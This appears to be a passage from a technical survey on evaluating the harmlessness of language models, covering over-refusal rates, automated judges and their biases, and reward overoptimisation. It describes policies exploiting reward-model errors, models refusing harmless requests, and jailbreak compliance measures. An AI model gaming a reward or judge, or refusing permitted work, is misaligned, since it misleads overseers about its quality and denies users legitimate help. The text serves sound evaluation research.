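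A more informative report would give the harmless rate for each group of raters. *DICES Dataset* (2023) provides the data to do this for 350 chatbot conversations. Each conversation has ratings from 123 people, whose gender, age group and ethnicity are recorded, and a label from a safety expert. An evaluator can use such data to check whether the apparent winner differs between groups of raters, or between the public and experts.

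### Violations, over-refusals and safe completions

Two absolute rates together can reveal evasiveness. The *violation rate* is the share of responses that break a safety policy, usually on prompts that invite harm, and the *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A model that refuses everything has a violation rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. In a comparison judged only on harmlessness, no other response could beat this model's refusals by being safer.

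*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) moves the safety judgment from the request to the response. It describes training that penalises unsafe responses in proportion to their severity and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safer alternative. This suits *dual-use* requests, where the same information could serve a student or an attacker, because the model can explain the general principle and leave out actionable steps.

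OpenAI tested the approach in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which had this training, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. The new training improved safety on dual-use prompts, made the remaining failures less severe and increased helpfulness. Human and automated evaluations both favoured it. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. The severity result is also valuable, because neither a win rate nor a violation rate measures how dangerous the remaining failures are.

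Some later work still uses refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change when the model refuses, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal. If that works as intended, the violation rate and the over-refusal rate should both stay the same, and only a comparison of helpfulness would detect the improvement.

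## Harmlessness judged by reward models and language models

Plotting win rate against KL takes thousands of comparisons, and few research groups can pay people to make them all. Many use an automated judge instead, in one of three ways. A reward model can score both responses, and the one with the higher score wins. A language model can choose between the two responses. A language model can also label each response separately as harmful or harmless, which gives a harmless rate for each model being evaluated.

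| | Reward model scores each response | Language model chooses between two | Language model labels each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the criterion | Preference labels | Written prompt | Written prompt |
| Result | Win rate | Win rate | Harmless rate |
| Two equally safe refusals | Higher score wins | Judge picks one, unless the prompt allows ties | Same label |
| Judgments per prompt to compare six models in every pairing | 6 | 15, or 30 if the judge sees both orders | 6 |

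A reward model's criterion is hard to inspect because it comes from preference labels. In Anthropic's dataset, crowdworkers provided those labels without a definition of harm to follow. When a language model is the judge, the evaluator writes the criterion down, so anyone can check how closely it relates to harm, and sometimes it is unrelated.

### What the judge prompts ask

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2 L, a large Google language model, to label responses one at a time. They prompted it to act as an expert rater of harmful responses and to consider whether each response is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice carelessly. The model then answers YES or NO.

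Curt refusals, courteous refusals and correct answers to innocent questions should all pass this test, so the harmless rate is a weak measure of a model's capability. Sidahmed and colleagues trained models of three sizes with reinforcement learning, separately for harmlessness and for helpfulness. Harmlessness training raised the harmless rate from 66.7% to 96.6% for the smallest model and from 75.5% to 96.6% for the largest. On helpfulness, the smallest won 5.9% of its comparisons and the largest won 63.0%.

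Prompts that ask for a choice vary more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o score two responses from 1 to 10, with the higher score winning. Here is their criterion beside two others:

| Evaluation | Judge | What the prompt asks about | Mentions harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | GPT-4 | Which response is more helpful | No |
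| Mudgal and colleagues, "helpfulness and harmlessness" | PaLM 2-L | Helpfulness, politeness, honesty, sophistication, emotional awareness and modest expertise | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Harmlessness, helpfulness and detail, as well as relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity | Yes, among other qualities |

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's car. One model refuses in a sentence, and the other gives full, accurate instructions. A judge that labels harm should pass the refusal and fail the instructions. A judge that picks the more helpful response may well choose the instructions, though it may also decide that helping a thief isn't helpful. GPT-4 made a similar judgment when it preferred the refusal in the hotel heir example. The prompt doesn't settle this, so the result depends on how the judge interprets "helpful".

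A merged prompt also leaves the weight of each criterion unspecified. Suppose the judge rates the refusal 10 for harmlessness, 2 for helpfulness and 1 for detail, and rates the instructions 1, 8 and 9. A plain average gives the refusal 4.3 and the instructions 6.0, so the harmful response wins. If harmlessness counts double, the refusal wins by 5.75 to 4.75. Zhang and colleagues' prompt sets no weights, so GPT-4o may apply different weights to different pairs.

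Zhang and colleagues used this judge on 500 prompts from a general feedback dataset. Policies trained with their reward model beat policies trained with two other reward models in 65.7% to 75.7% of comparisons, and fewer than 1% were ties. Most pairs of responses to ordinary prompts are presumably equally harmless. If so, the other qualities decided nearly all of these wins, and the result is good evidence about overall quality but very little evidence about harm.

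### DPO's dialogue result and its check against people

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on single-turn conversations from Anthropic's dataset, with the preferred responses in the test data as the baseline. They first trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the preferred responses and then applied DPO.

DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat those responses, and it did at least as well as best-of-128. The researchers used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO because they found no prompt or temperature at which a public PPO model trained on the same dataset outperformed the base Pythia model.

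GPT-4 chose the more *helpful* response in every comparison, so the win rate doesn't measure harmlessness, even though the dataset's name includes "harmless". If the preferred response to a dangerous request was a refusal, one model could win by complying and another by refusing more politely, and the win rate would count both wins the same.

The published examples also include a clear mistake by GPT-4. A user asked for 7 plus 2. The dataset's preferred response was "11", while the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented method of arithmetic. GPT-4 chose "11", calling it direct and accurate. The printed explanation is identical to the one for a question about the Second World War, so one of the two may be a copying error, but Rafailov and colleagues themselves describe the verdict on the sum as wrong. A judge that makes this kind of mistake could also miss harmful errors,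 such as a wrong dose in medical advice.

To find out how far they could trust GPT-4, the researchers recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a background in computer science. Each compared 25 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. One summary in each pair came from PPO at temperature 0, and the other from one of three models. The table shows GPT-4's results when the researchers prompted it for concision. The last column shows how often a judge would agree with people if it always chose the model that people preferred overall.

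| Model compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 | GPT-4 agrees with people | People agree with each other | Always choosing the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 54% | 67% | 65% | 58% |
| Model before preference training | 43% | 32% | 79% | not measured | 57% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 17% | 12% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The 85% agreement is the weakest evidence, although it is the highest figure. People preferred the temperature-0 summaries 83% of the time, so a judge that always chose them would reach nearly the same agreement without reading anything. The DPO row is more informative because people's preferences were more evenly split. There, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, which supports the researchers' view that it was a reasonable substitute for a human rater. But GPT-4's win rates still differed from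 people's by up to 11 points because its disagreements with them didn't cancel out, and it undervalued the model that had not yet had preference training.

All of this concerns summaries. Rafailov and colleagues report no such check for dialogue, and a judge that can tell which summary covers the main points of a post may not be able to tell which response is more dangerous.

### Controlled Decoding

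Mudgal and colleagues report a win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness together, which they call HH. Their method, controlled decoding, steers a language model without changing its weights. It trains a second model, the *prefix scorer*, to predict how an unfinished response will turn out:

V(prefix) = the average reward of the finished responses if the base model continues from that prefix

There are two ways to use these predictions. *Tokenwise* control multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token by e^(λV), where V is the prediction with that token added. A larger λ steers harder. *Blockwise* control draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest V, and repeats until the response is complete. If a block is as long as the whole response, this is best-of-N with the prefix scorer in place of the reward model.

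The researchers also trained the prefix scorer in two ways. The first, adapted from the earlier method FUDGE, trains the scorer's prediction at each point to match the reward for the whole response. The second, their own CD-Q, trains it to match the average prediction one token later and uses the actual reward only at the end of the response.

The base model was PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family. The reward model was another PaLM 2-XXS, trained on both parts of Anthropic's dataset. It scored the preferred response higher in 80.4% of training pairs but only 70.9% of test pairs. The prefix scorers were right on about 63% of the same test pairs, so their steering signal was weaker than the reward model's could have been. Training and test prompts came from Reddit conversations. PaLM 2-L then compared each response with one from the base model.

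At equal KL, best-of-N had the highest win rate. Blockwise control came next with either prefix scorer, and Mudgal and colleagues describe blockwise CD-Q as far ahead of PPO and IPO. Tokenwise control gained little over the trained methods. The order is probably sound, as far as KL goes, because the researchers used an upper bound for the leaders:

KL ≤ (ln K − (K − 1)/K) × number of blocks

With K = 8, each block adds at most 1.20 nats of KL divergence from the base model, so a two-block response diverges by at most 2.41 nats. Best-of-N and blockwise control lead even though any overestimate of their divergence counts against them.

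Combining DPO with blockwise control saved computation. At about 5 nats, the combination with K = 8 did as well as blockwise control alone with K = 32. The prefix scorer also worked without further training on PaLM 2-XS, a larger base model, where it matched best-of-N.

### What the HH score can show

Steering for HH made responses longer. In a separate test with the FUDGE scorer, Mudgal and colleagues penalized length when choosing each block. This kept the average length close to the base model's, but the HH win rate fell. They show the drop in a plot without giving numbers.

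The judge may prefer long responses, a bias that the next section covers. Longer responses may also be better, because they have room for a caveat or a second suggestion. A third explanation is that the method often passes over the block with the highest reward when it chooses among K blocks by both reward and length. This would lower the win rate even if length did not affect the judge's decisions. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could compare the two models only on pairs of responses of about equal length.

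The HH score is weak evidence about harmlessness because the judge's prompt never mentions harm and Reddit conversations aren't attempts to elicit it. Suppose 2% of the prompts invite a harmful response. Winning all of those comparisons instead of half would raise a method's overall win rate by only one percentage point, and a method that lost all of them could still report a 70% win rate by winning 71.4% of the rest.

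The score can show that a method makes replies to ordinary conversation more helpful and pleasant, as judged by PaLM 2-L. It can also show that one method uses a noisy reward better than another at the same KL, which is mainly what the researchers wanted to know. Mudgal and colleagues report that alignment techniques did not consistently improve safety, and they urge extreme care in applying them.

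Other evaluations use prompts chosen to test harmlessness. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how often a model complies with an unsafe request made plainly and, separately, how often it complies when the request comes with a *jailbreak*, a trick meant to get around its training. An alignment method that does well on one measure could still do badly on the other.

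### When the reward keeps rising and quality falls

*Reward overoptimisation* occurs when the training reward keeps rising but quality no longer rises with it. A reward model that orders 71% of test pairs correctly gets the other 29% wrong, and training reinforces high-scoring responses even when the score is mistaken. Early in training, most high-scoring responses are good. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, more of each further gain in reward comes from the reward model's mistakes.

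Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human labels would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the people. It labelled the pairs on which the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised policies against a proxy and had the gold model score the results. As the policies moved away from the baseline, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

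gain = d × (α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, where d is twice as large and the KL is therefore four times as large. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar design with prompts unlike those they had trained the proxies on. The proxies and the policy each had 2 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. They increased N in best-of-N from 1 to 405, which raises the KL from 0 to about 5 nats by the usual formula. They also trained policies with PPO.

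Whether a proxy remained reliable depended on the optimisation method. With GRM, a reward model that also learns to generate text, the gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-N as N increased. With ODIN, which scores quality and length separately, it rose modestly under best-of-N but fell under PPO. Either test alone would have made one of these models look safe. The researchers' own model, SMORM, learns an overall preference and ratings of separate qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and its gold score rose in both tests.

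The gold score also comes from a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained none of their proxies on the gold model's labels, so a falling gold score could partly reflect the proxy and gold models scoring responses by different standards. Their win rates judged by GPT-4o, a separate model, also favoured SMORM, which makes this explanation less likely.

DPO has the same problem even though it uses no reward model, because it learns from the same imperfect labels. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in their dialogue win rate late in training and suggested overoptimisation as a possible cause. They could see the decline because GPT-4, which judged the responses, was not used in training.

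### Why the judge should not be the training reward

If the reward model used in training also judges the outputs, the evaluation cannot detect overoptimisation. To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a response's quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and the reward is their sum. This reward model orders 75% of random pairs of baseline responses correctly, which is fairly typical of the accuracies reported here.

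Now use this reward for best-of-16, and compare the chosen responses with single responses from the baseline. Half of the average gain in reward is quality and half is error, because selection can't tell one from the other. The win rate depends on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy on random baseline pairs | Win rate of best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward | 75% | 94% |
| A judge whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the training reward's | 75% | 85% |
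| A judge with unrelated errors | 75% | 74% |
| A perfect judge of quality | 100% | 83% |

The three imperfect judges are equally accurate on ordinary responses, yet their results differ by 20 points. The training reward overstates the improvement because it repeats the mistakes that led to each choice. The judge with unrelated errors understates it because random errors pull any win rate towards 50%. Understatement is less of a problem when comparing methods, because it doesn't favour a method for exploiting the reward model. The 85% result is nearly right only because the overstatement and understatement almost cancel in this example.

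An accuracy figure can't reveal this difference between judges. An evaluator also needs to know where a judge's opinions come from.

Balashankar and colleagues judge harmlessness with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller one, so the two are only partly independent. The larger model may correct mistakes caused by the smaller model's size, such as missing a negation in a long sentence, but it will still learn any mistakes in the labels. For example, many of the preferred responses in Anthropic's harmlessness data were simply confused. Both reward models can learn from these pairs that confusion is safe, and a policy that learns to act confused will then win with either judge.

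Increasing a reward model's size also seems to add little accuracy after a point. When Sidahmed and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the harmlessness data, the accuracies were 73.4%, 77.0% and 76.6%, from smallest to largest. Plausibly, all three were approaching a limit set by inconsistent labels. Random inconsistency does little harm beyond limiting accuracy, but if the labels are consistently wrong, a better reward model learns the error more faithfully.

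The judge in Mudgal and colleagues' experiment, PaLM 2-L, is independent in a different way. It was given a written prompt and was not trained on the preference pairs for this task, so it need not share the reward model's errors about them. But the policy, the reward model and the judge are all from the PaLM 2 family, and language models sometimes rate text from their own family higher. A judge from a different family, trained on different labels, would be safer.

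### Ensembles and panels

Averaging several reward models should reduce errors, provided that the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Some of their ensembles combined reward models that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training, on preference data. Others combined models that had differed since pretraining, the initial training on general text. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with separate pretraining did best.

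Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem, because the members had all learned from the same preference data and shared some errors that a policy could still exploit. Averaging removes only the errors on which the models differ. The researchers also found that optimising for helpfulness made responses longer, and Mudgal and colleagues later found the same. Citing the ensemble study, they expected clear overfitting beyond 10 nats, so they kept their comparisons below that.

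The same limit applies to panels of judges used for evaluation. Suppose three judges each choose correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then correct 89.6% of the time. If two of them always agree, they outvote the third, and the panel is correct only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Azmat and colleagues, at IBM, used two panels to compare methods for correcting or preventing harmful responses. One has three prompted language models and the other has three reward models:

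| Panel | Members | Model families |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language models | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22B | Llama, Llama, Mistral |
| Reward models | Skywork-Reward-V2, INF-ORM, Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Qwen, Llama, Gemma |

They chose the reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a reward model benchmark with a separate safety score. They considered this score as well as overall rank, and looked for models built on different model families. Considering the safety score is better than choosing by overall accuracy alone, because a reward model can be good at judging mathematics or style but poor at judging harm.

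Several of the six judges are related. Two of the three language models are Llamas, and some of the systems under test are also Llama or Mistral models. Two of the reward models come from the same developer, Skywork, and may share training data. The second panel is still useful because none of the systems under test is a Qwen or Gemma model. If both panels rank two methods the same way, one model family's bias toward its own style is unlikely to explain the result.

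Running six judges is expensive. A cheaper check is to rerun a few hundred randomly chosen comparisons with a judge from another model family and see whether the same method still wins. If the judges disagree, that is a good reason to add human evaluation, though they can also agree and both be wrong.

### How accurate are harm labels?

A judge that labels single responses is easy to test because several datasets contain human-labelled responses. Azmat and colleagues asked a range of models whether the assistant's message was "universally harmful". Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, an IBM model, was the best overall. Its labels matched the human labels on 79.4% of responses in BeaverTails, which covers 14 kinds of harm, and on 95.3% in XSTest-Response.

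The second figure is less impressive than it looks. From the accuracy, precision and F1 score that Azmat and colleagues report, one can work out roughly what happened to every 1,000 responses in XSTest-Response:

| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless |
|---|---|---|
| People say harmful | 134 | 40 |
| People say harmless | 7 | 819 |

The judge missed 40 of 174 harmful responses, or 23%. A judge that called everything harmless would have been right 83% of the time. The higher accuracy on XSTest-Response may therefore come largely from its many easy, harmless responses. The same is likely whenever the models being tested are already fairly safe.

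The word "universally" may partly explain the misses. A response that endangers only some readers, such as a diet plan that is risky for diabetics, might not count as universally harmful. Azmat and colleagues didn't test other wordings, so this is a guess.

Judges can also flag safe responses as harmful. Ethical-aligner, one of the models in the test, rewrites harmful responses and is supposed to leave safe ones alone. It doesn't give labels, so the researchers counted a response as flagged if the rewrite differed enough from the original. By this measure it caught up to 98.7% of harmful responses, but on XSTest-Response only 17.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. About the same share of all responses in that dataset are harmful, so a judge that flagged every response would be about as precise. A method judged this way would score better by producing text the aligner tends not to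 edit.

Sidahmed and colleagues checked their YES-or-NO judge on 50 samples and found 90.7% agreement with people. With so few samples, the true agreement could easily be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. After training, their methods' harmless rates differ by less than two points. For example, the rate was 96.6% when they updated every weight of the largest model and 98.2% with a variant that takes less compute to train. The check supports the rise from 75.5% to the high nineties, but not the claim that this variant is safer.

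Some researchers label their data with a *guard model*, a language model trained to detect harmful text. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, built a system that identifies the kind of harm in a response and passes the response to a matching component for correction. Their data already had human or machine labels, but not for their six categories, which include profanity, social bias and violence, so they relabeled all of it with Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, an IBM guard model.

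The part of the system that identifies the harm reached an F1 score above 80% against Granite Guardian's labels, which it also learned from. If Granite Guardian mislabels a racist speech quoted in a history lesson as social bias, the system gets credit for making the same mistake. A few hundred human labels on the test set would show how well the system agrees with people.

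## Known biases of automated judges

A judge is biased if it prefers one kind of response even when the responses are equal on the quality being tested. For example, a harmlessness judge has a length bias if it consistently picks the longer of two equally safe refusals.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from judgment error, which comes from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it can't calculate the root has made an error, whereas one that accepts 7 only when it is in bold is biased.

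Whether a preference is a bias depends on what the test measures. A sentiment classifier is supposed to score cheerful film reviews higher than gloomy ones, but a judge that compares refusals for harmlessness is biased if it rates a refusal higher for being cheerful.

Repeating a comparison exposes random error but not bias. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reran 11 language-model judges on the same safety comparisons at temperature 0. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but win rates moved by only 0.5 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. A bias shifts verdicts in one direction, so its effects don't cancel. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, 16 of them for both random error and bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts on every rerun, yet they had the two largest order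 biases in the group.

### Testing for bias

One simple way to test for a bias is to have the judge compare a response with a copy that differs only in the suspect feature, such as bold type. An unbiased judge calls a tie or picks each version half the time.

Zhou and colleagues instead used pairs of responses where people had preferred one. They added the feature to the worse response, removed it from the better one, and counted how many of the judge's correct verdicts became wrong (the flip rate). To test order, they moved the worse response into first place. The table gives the flip rates for three prompted language models and two reward models, both built on Llama 3.1 8B.

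| Feature | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.2% | 30.5% | 41.2% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1% | 13.7% | 22.4% | 46.8% | 20.4% |
| Emotional tone | 5.5% | 8.3% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Order | 9.6% | 9.1% | 45.8% | – | – |

Response order can't affect a reward model that scores each response separately, but the other features are part of the text, so they can affect any judge. Skywork-Reward-V2 is less biased than its predecessor on all three, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to more and cleaner preference data.

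Some prompted judges change their verdicts even when a comparison is repeated unchanged. To account for this, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges chose the same response again, both after the order was swapped and when nothing was changed. GPT-4-Turbo did so 81.8% of the time after a swap and 85.6% of the time without one, so order explains little of its inconsistency. For ChatGPT the figures were 56.6% and 90.6%, so order had a large effect.

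### Order of presentation

Some judges favour the response that comes first in the prompt, and others favour the second. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of responses in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%. They used MT-Bench, a benchmark of general questions with human preference labels.

| Judge | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
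| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points |

If an evaluator always puts the aligned policy's response in the position the judge favours, its win rate rises by the size of the judge's position bias, compared with the average over both orders. Recent, capable models generally have less of this bias, but that of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, is still larger than many reported gains.

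A judge that shows little position bias on one task may show more on another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared news summaries in both orders. Its answers depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second for 794 of these, and whichever came first for one. GPT-4o-mini also mostly favoured the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. That sample is small, but it suggests that the direction of the bias can also depend on the task.

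The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge every pair in both orders and average the verdicts, which doubles the number of judgments. Randomizing the order requires no extra judgments and also removes the average advantage of either position, but it leaves more noise in each verdict.

Swapping removes the advantage of a position, but it can't recover what the judge would have decided without the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested older open models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. On 55.4% of pairs, the judge named a different winner after the swap. A judge that guessed at random would do so only half the time, so these judges were following position. Averaging two opposite verdicts produces a tie. If 55.4% of pairs become ties and a method wins 80% of the rest, its win rate is only 63%. A report should therefore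 give the share of pairs that reversed, and the evaluator needs a better judge if that share is high.

Position bias is worse when a judge compares more than two responses at once. With three or four responses, most of the judges that Ye and colleagues tested made the same choice less than half the time after the order changed.

A prompted judge that labels one response at a time avoids this problem, but its labels may depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores or criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines this effect and proposes rotating the list so that each item appears equally often in each position, then averaging the results.

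### Length

Length is harder to test than order, because a longer response often contains more. The evaluator has to lengthen a response without improving it.

Ye and colleagues had a language model pad the weaker answer to factual questions. The six judges they tested kept their original verdicts 88% to 98% of the time, compared with 97% to almost 100% when the answers were unchanged. Some judges favored longer answers, but others penalized excessive length, so evaluators have to check the direction of the length bias for each judge.

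More recent evidence is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length, at most 0.011 for any of their 21 judges. But they didn't control for quality, so a judge that favors longer responses could still show no correlation if the longer responses in the test happened to be worse.

The flip rates from Zhou and colleagues, such as 30.5% for o4-mini, are better evidence of bias because they come from deliberate changes in length. But another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked whether the better response was still better after the rewriting, and only 291 of the 500 length pairs passed. Gemini may have rejected some pairs because length biased its judgments too, in which case the test left out some of the most misleading pairs.

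People also tend to prefer longer responses. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), always choosing the longer response matches about 57% of human choices in two large datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Automated judges often favour length more strongly than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people and automated judges compared responses that researchers had altered in one respect at a time. Language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

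A judge's bias toward longer responses usually raises the win rate of a method that lengthens them. This bias may be one reason the win rate fell when Mudgal and colleagues limited response length in controlled decoding.

### How a length-controlled win rate works

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) introduced the best-known correction for length bias. It estimates what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

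AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and its judge gives a probability of preferring the model's response on each. The correction first fits a formula to these probabilities:

P(model preferred) = logistic(model term + length term + prompt term)

The logistic function is the same one as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The model term is one number for the model's overall advantage over the baseline. The prompt term allows for the fact that some prompts are harder for the baseline than others. The length term is

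φ × tanh(d / s)

where d is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The fitted number φ measures how strongly verdicts vary with length. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a response that is already much longer gains little from extra words.

The researchers estimate the difficulty of each prompt once, from the results of many models. They then fit the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. To calculate the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero on every prompt, recalculate the probabilities and average them.

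The table shows the probability of a win at three differences in length when the model term is 0.2, the prompt term is 0 and φ is 1.

| Model's response | Length term | Probability of a win |
|---|---|---|
| Same length as the baseline's | 0 | 55% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 0.76 | 72% |
| Longer by two standard deviations | 0.96 | 76% |

The correction uses 55% in every case. It also keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 55% into 45%.

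To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues compared a version of GPT-4 Turbo with its own ordinary responses. Its win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. The correction changed these rates to 41.9% and 51.6%. The remaining gap may be a bias that the correction missed, or the concise answers may have been worse.

A developer could try to exploit the length correction by truncating the responses on which a model does badly, so that the regression attributes those losses to length and discounts them. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty that keeps φ, the weight on length, low unless the data clearly support a higher value.

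The regression used to correct for length bias works only if the difference in length between the model's and the baseline's responses varies. If the model's responses were all longer by the same amount, the regression couldn't separate the effect of length on wins from the effect of quality.

Length correction can also remove a real difference in safety. Suppose an aligned policy refuses some dangerous requests in one sentence and answers others at length. A good harmlessness judge will prefer the refusals, which are also shorter, so the length coefficient φ will be negative. Setting the length term to zero then removes some of the credit for refusing. A safer approach is to label each response as harmful or harmless first, then correct for length only in pairs where both responses have the same label.

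Corrections inside a reward model also have drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier work that balanced length in the training data or separated length from quality in the score. Both methods made scores less dependent on length, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. Training against a corrected reward may also push a policy towards other features, such as flattery or a confident tone.

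### Lists, bold type and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested formatting bias by comparing responses that contained a formatting feature with copies that had it removed. It used 200 pairs per feature and counted each tie as half a win. The table gives the win rate of the version with the feature, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo and two reward models.

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
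|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 89.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 68.5% | 50.5% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Links | 87.3% | 64.5% | 27.0% |

With 200 pairs, random variation can move a result by about seven points, so ArmoRM's results for lists and emojis are consistent with no bias. ArmoRM scores several qualities separately before combining them, which may reduce bias. The other biases are large, and their direction can differ between judges. Adding emojis to every response would raise a method's win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and lower it with FsfairX.

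People share some of these preferences, though the evidence is less direct. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred responses and 4.5% of rejected ones contained bold type. When GPT-4 judged responses on AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Better models may use more bold type, so some of the difference between preferred and rejected responses could reflect quality. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour lists, bold type and exclamation marks, but that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links.

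A reward model can learn a formatting preference from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues first removed every response with a list from a training set, and the resulting reward model had no preference for lists, with a win rate of 51%. They then added pairs in which only the preferred response had a list. Adding just 0.7% as many pairs as the original data contained raised the win rate of lists to 77.5%. Filtering isn't a complete solution, since a reward model trained on data without any bold type still preferred it 57.5% of the time.

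The simplest remedy is to strip the formatting from both responses before the judge sees them, but instructions may be harder to follow without numbered steps. An evaluator could instead add a term for formatting to Dubois and colleagues' regression, though this corrects only for the features the evaluator thinks to include.

Training a judge to resist bias works fairly well. Zhou and colleagues trained a small Qwen judge on pairs in which the worse response had a tempting feature. Its average flip rate across 12 biases was 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after similar training without those pairs. But the judge agreed slightly less often with the reference labels on four general benchmarks. The training covered the same kinds of bias as the test, so the judge may do less well on a new kind.

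### Emotional tone

Tone had a larger effect than length in the tests by Ye and colleagues. They rewrote answers to factual questions in an emotional tone without changing the facts, and the six judges kept their original verdicts only 65% to 80% of the time. The judges tended to mark emotional answers down. A cheerful tone had the least effect and a fearful tone the most.

The much lower flip rates for tone in Zhou and colleagues' test don't contradict this, because the researchers added emotion to the worse response. A judge that dislikes emotion would then be even more likely to choose the better response, which the test doesn't count as a flip. Evaluators should add a feature to each response in turn to detect both a preference for it and an aversion to it.

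Reward models may instead have a modest bias towards a positive tone. Revel and colleagues used a language model to rewrite about 1% of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset, changing the style while keeping the meaning. Among pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly before the rewriting, the odds of a mistake afterwards were 13% higher if the preferred response had become less positive, and 12% higher if the rejected one had become more positive.

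A method that makes refusals warmer could therefore score higher with a reward model and lower with a prompted judge, even if it doesn't change how safe the responses are. Tone also affects people's judgments. Zhang and colleagues found that people tend to prefer an affirmative opening, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that they favour responses that agree with their beliefs.

Rewriting both responses in a neutral tone before judging would remove the difference in tone, but it might also remove insults or threats that are relevant to harmlessness. Ye and colleagues suggest telling the judge what to ignore, or asking a language model to look for bias before the comparison. GPT-4-Turbo detected 96% of the cases in which they had added emotion, and Claude 3.5 detected 72%. These figures don't measure how often the models would wrongly flag ordinary text.

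### Text from the judge's own family

A judge may rate its own responses highly because they are better, so high self-ratings alone don't show bias. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo scored its own responses 9.4% higher than other models scored them, while ChatGPT scored its own 16.6% lower. This comparison doesn't distinguish bias toward or against a model's own responses from a tendency to score all responses high or low.

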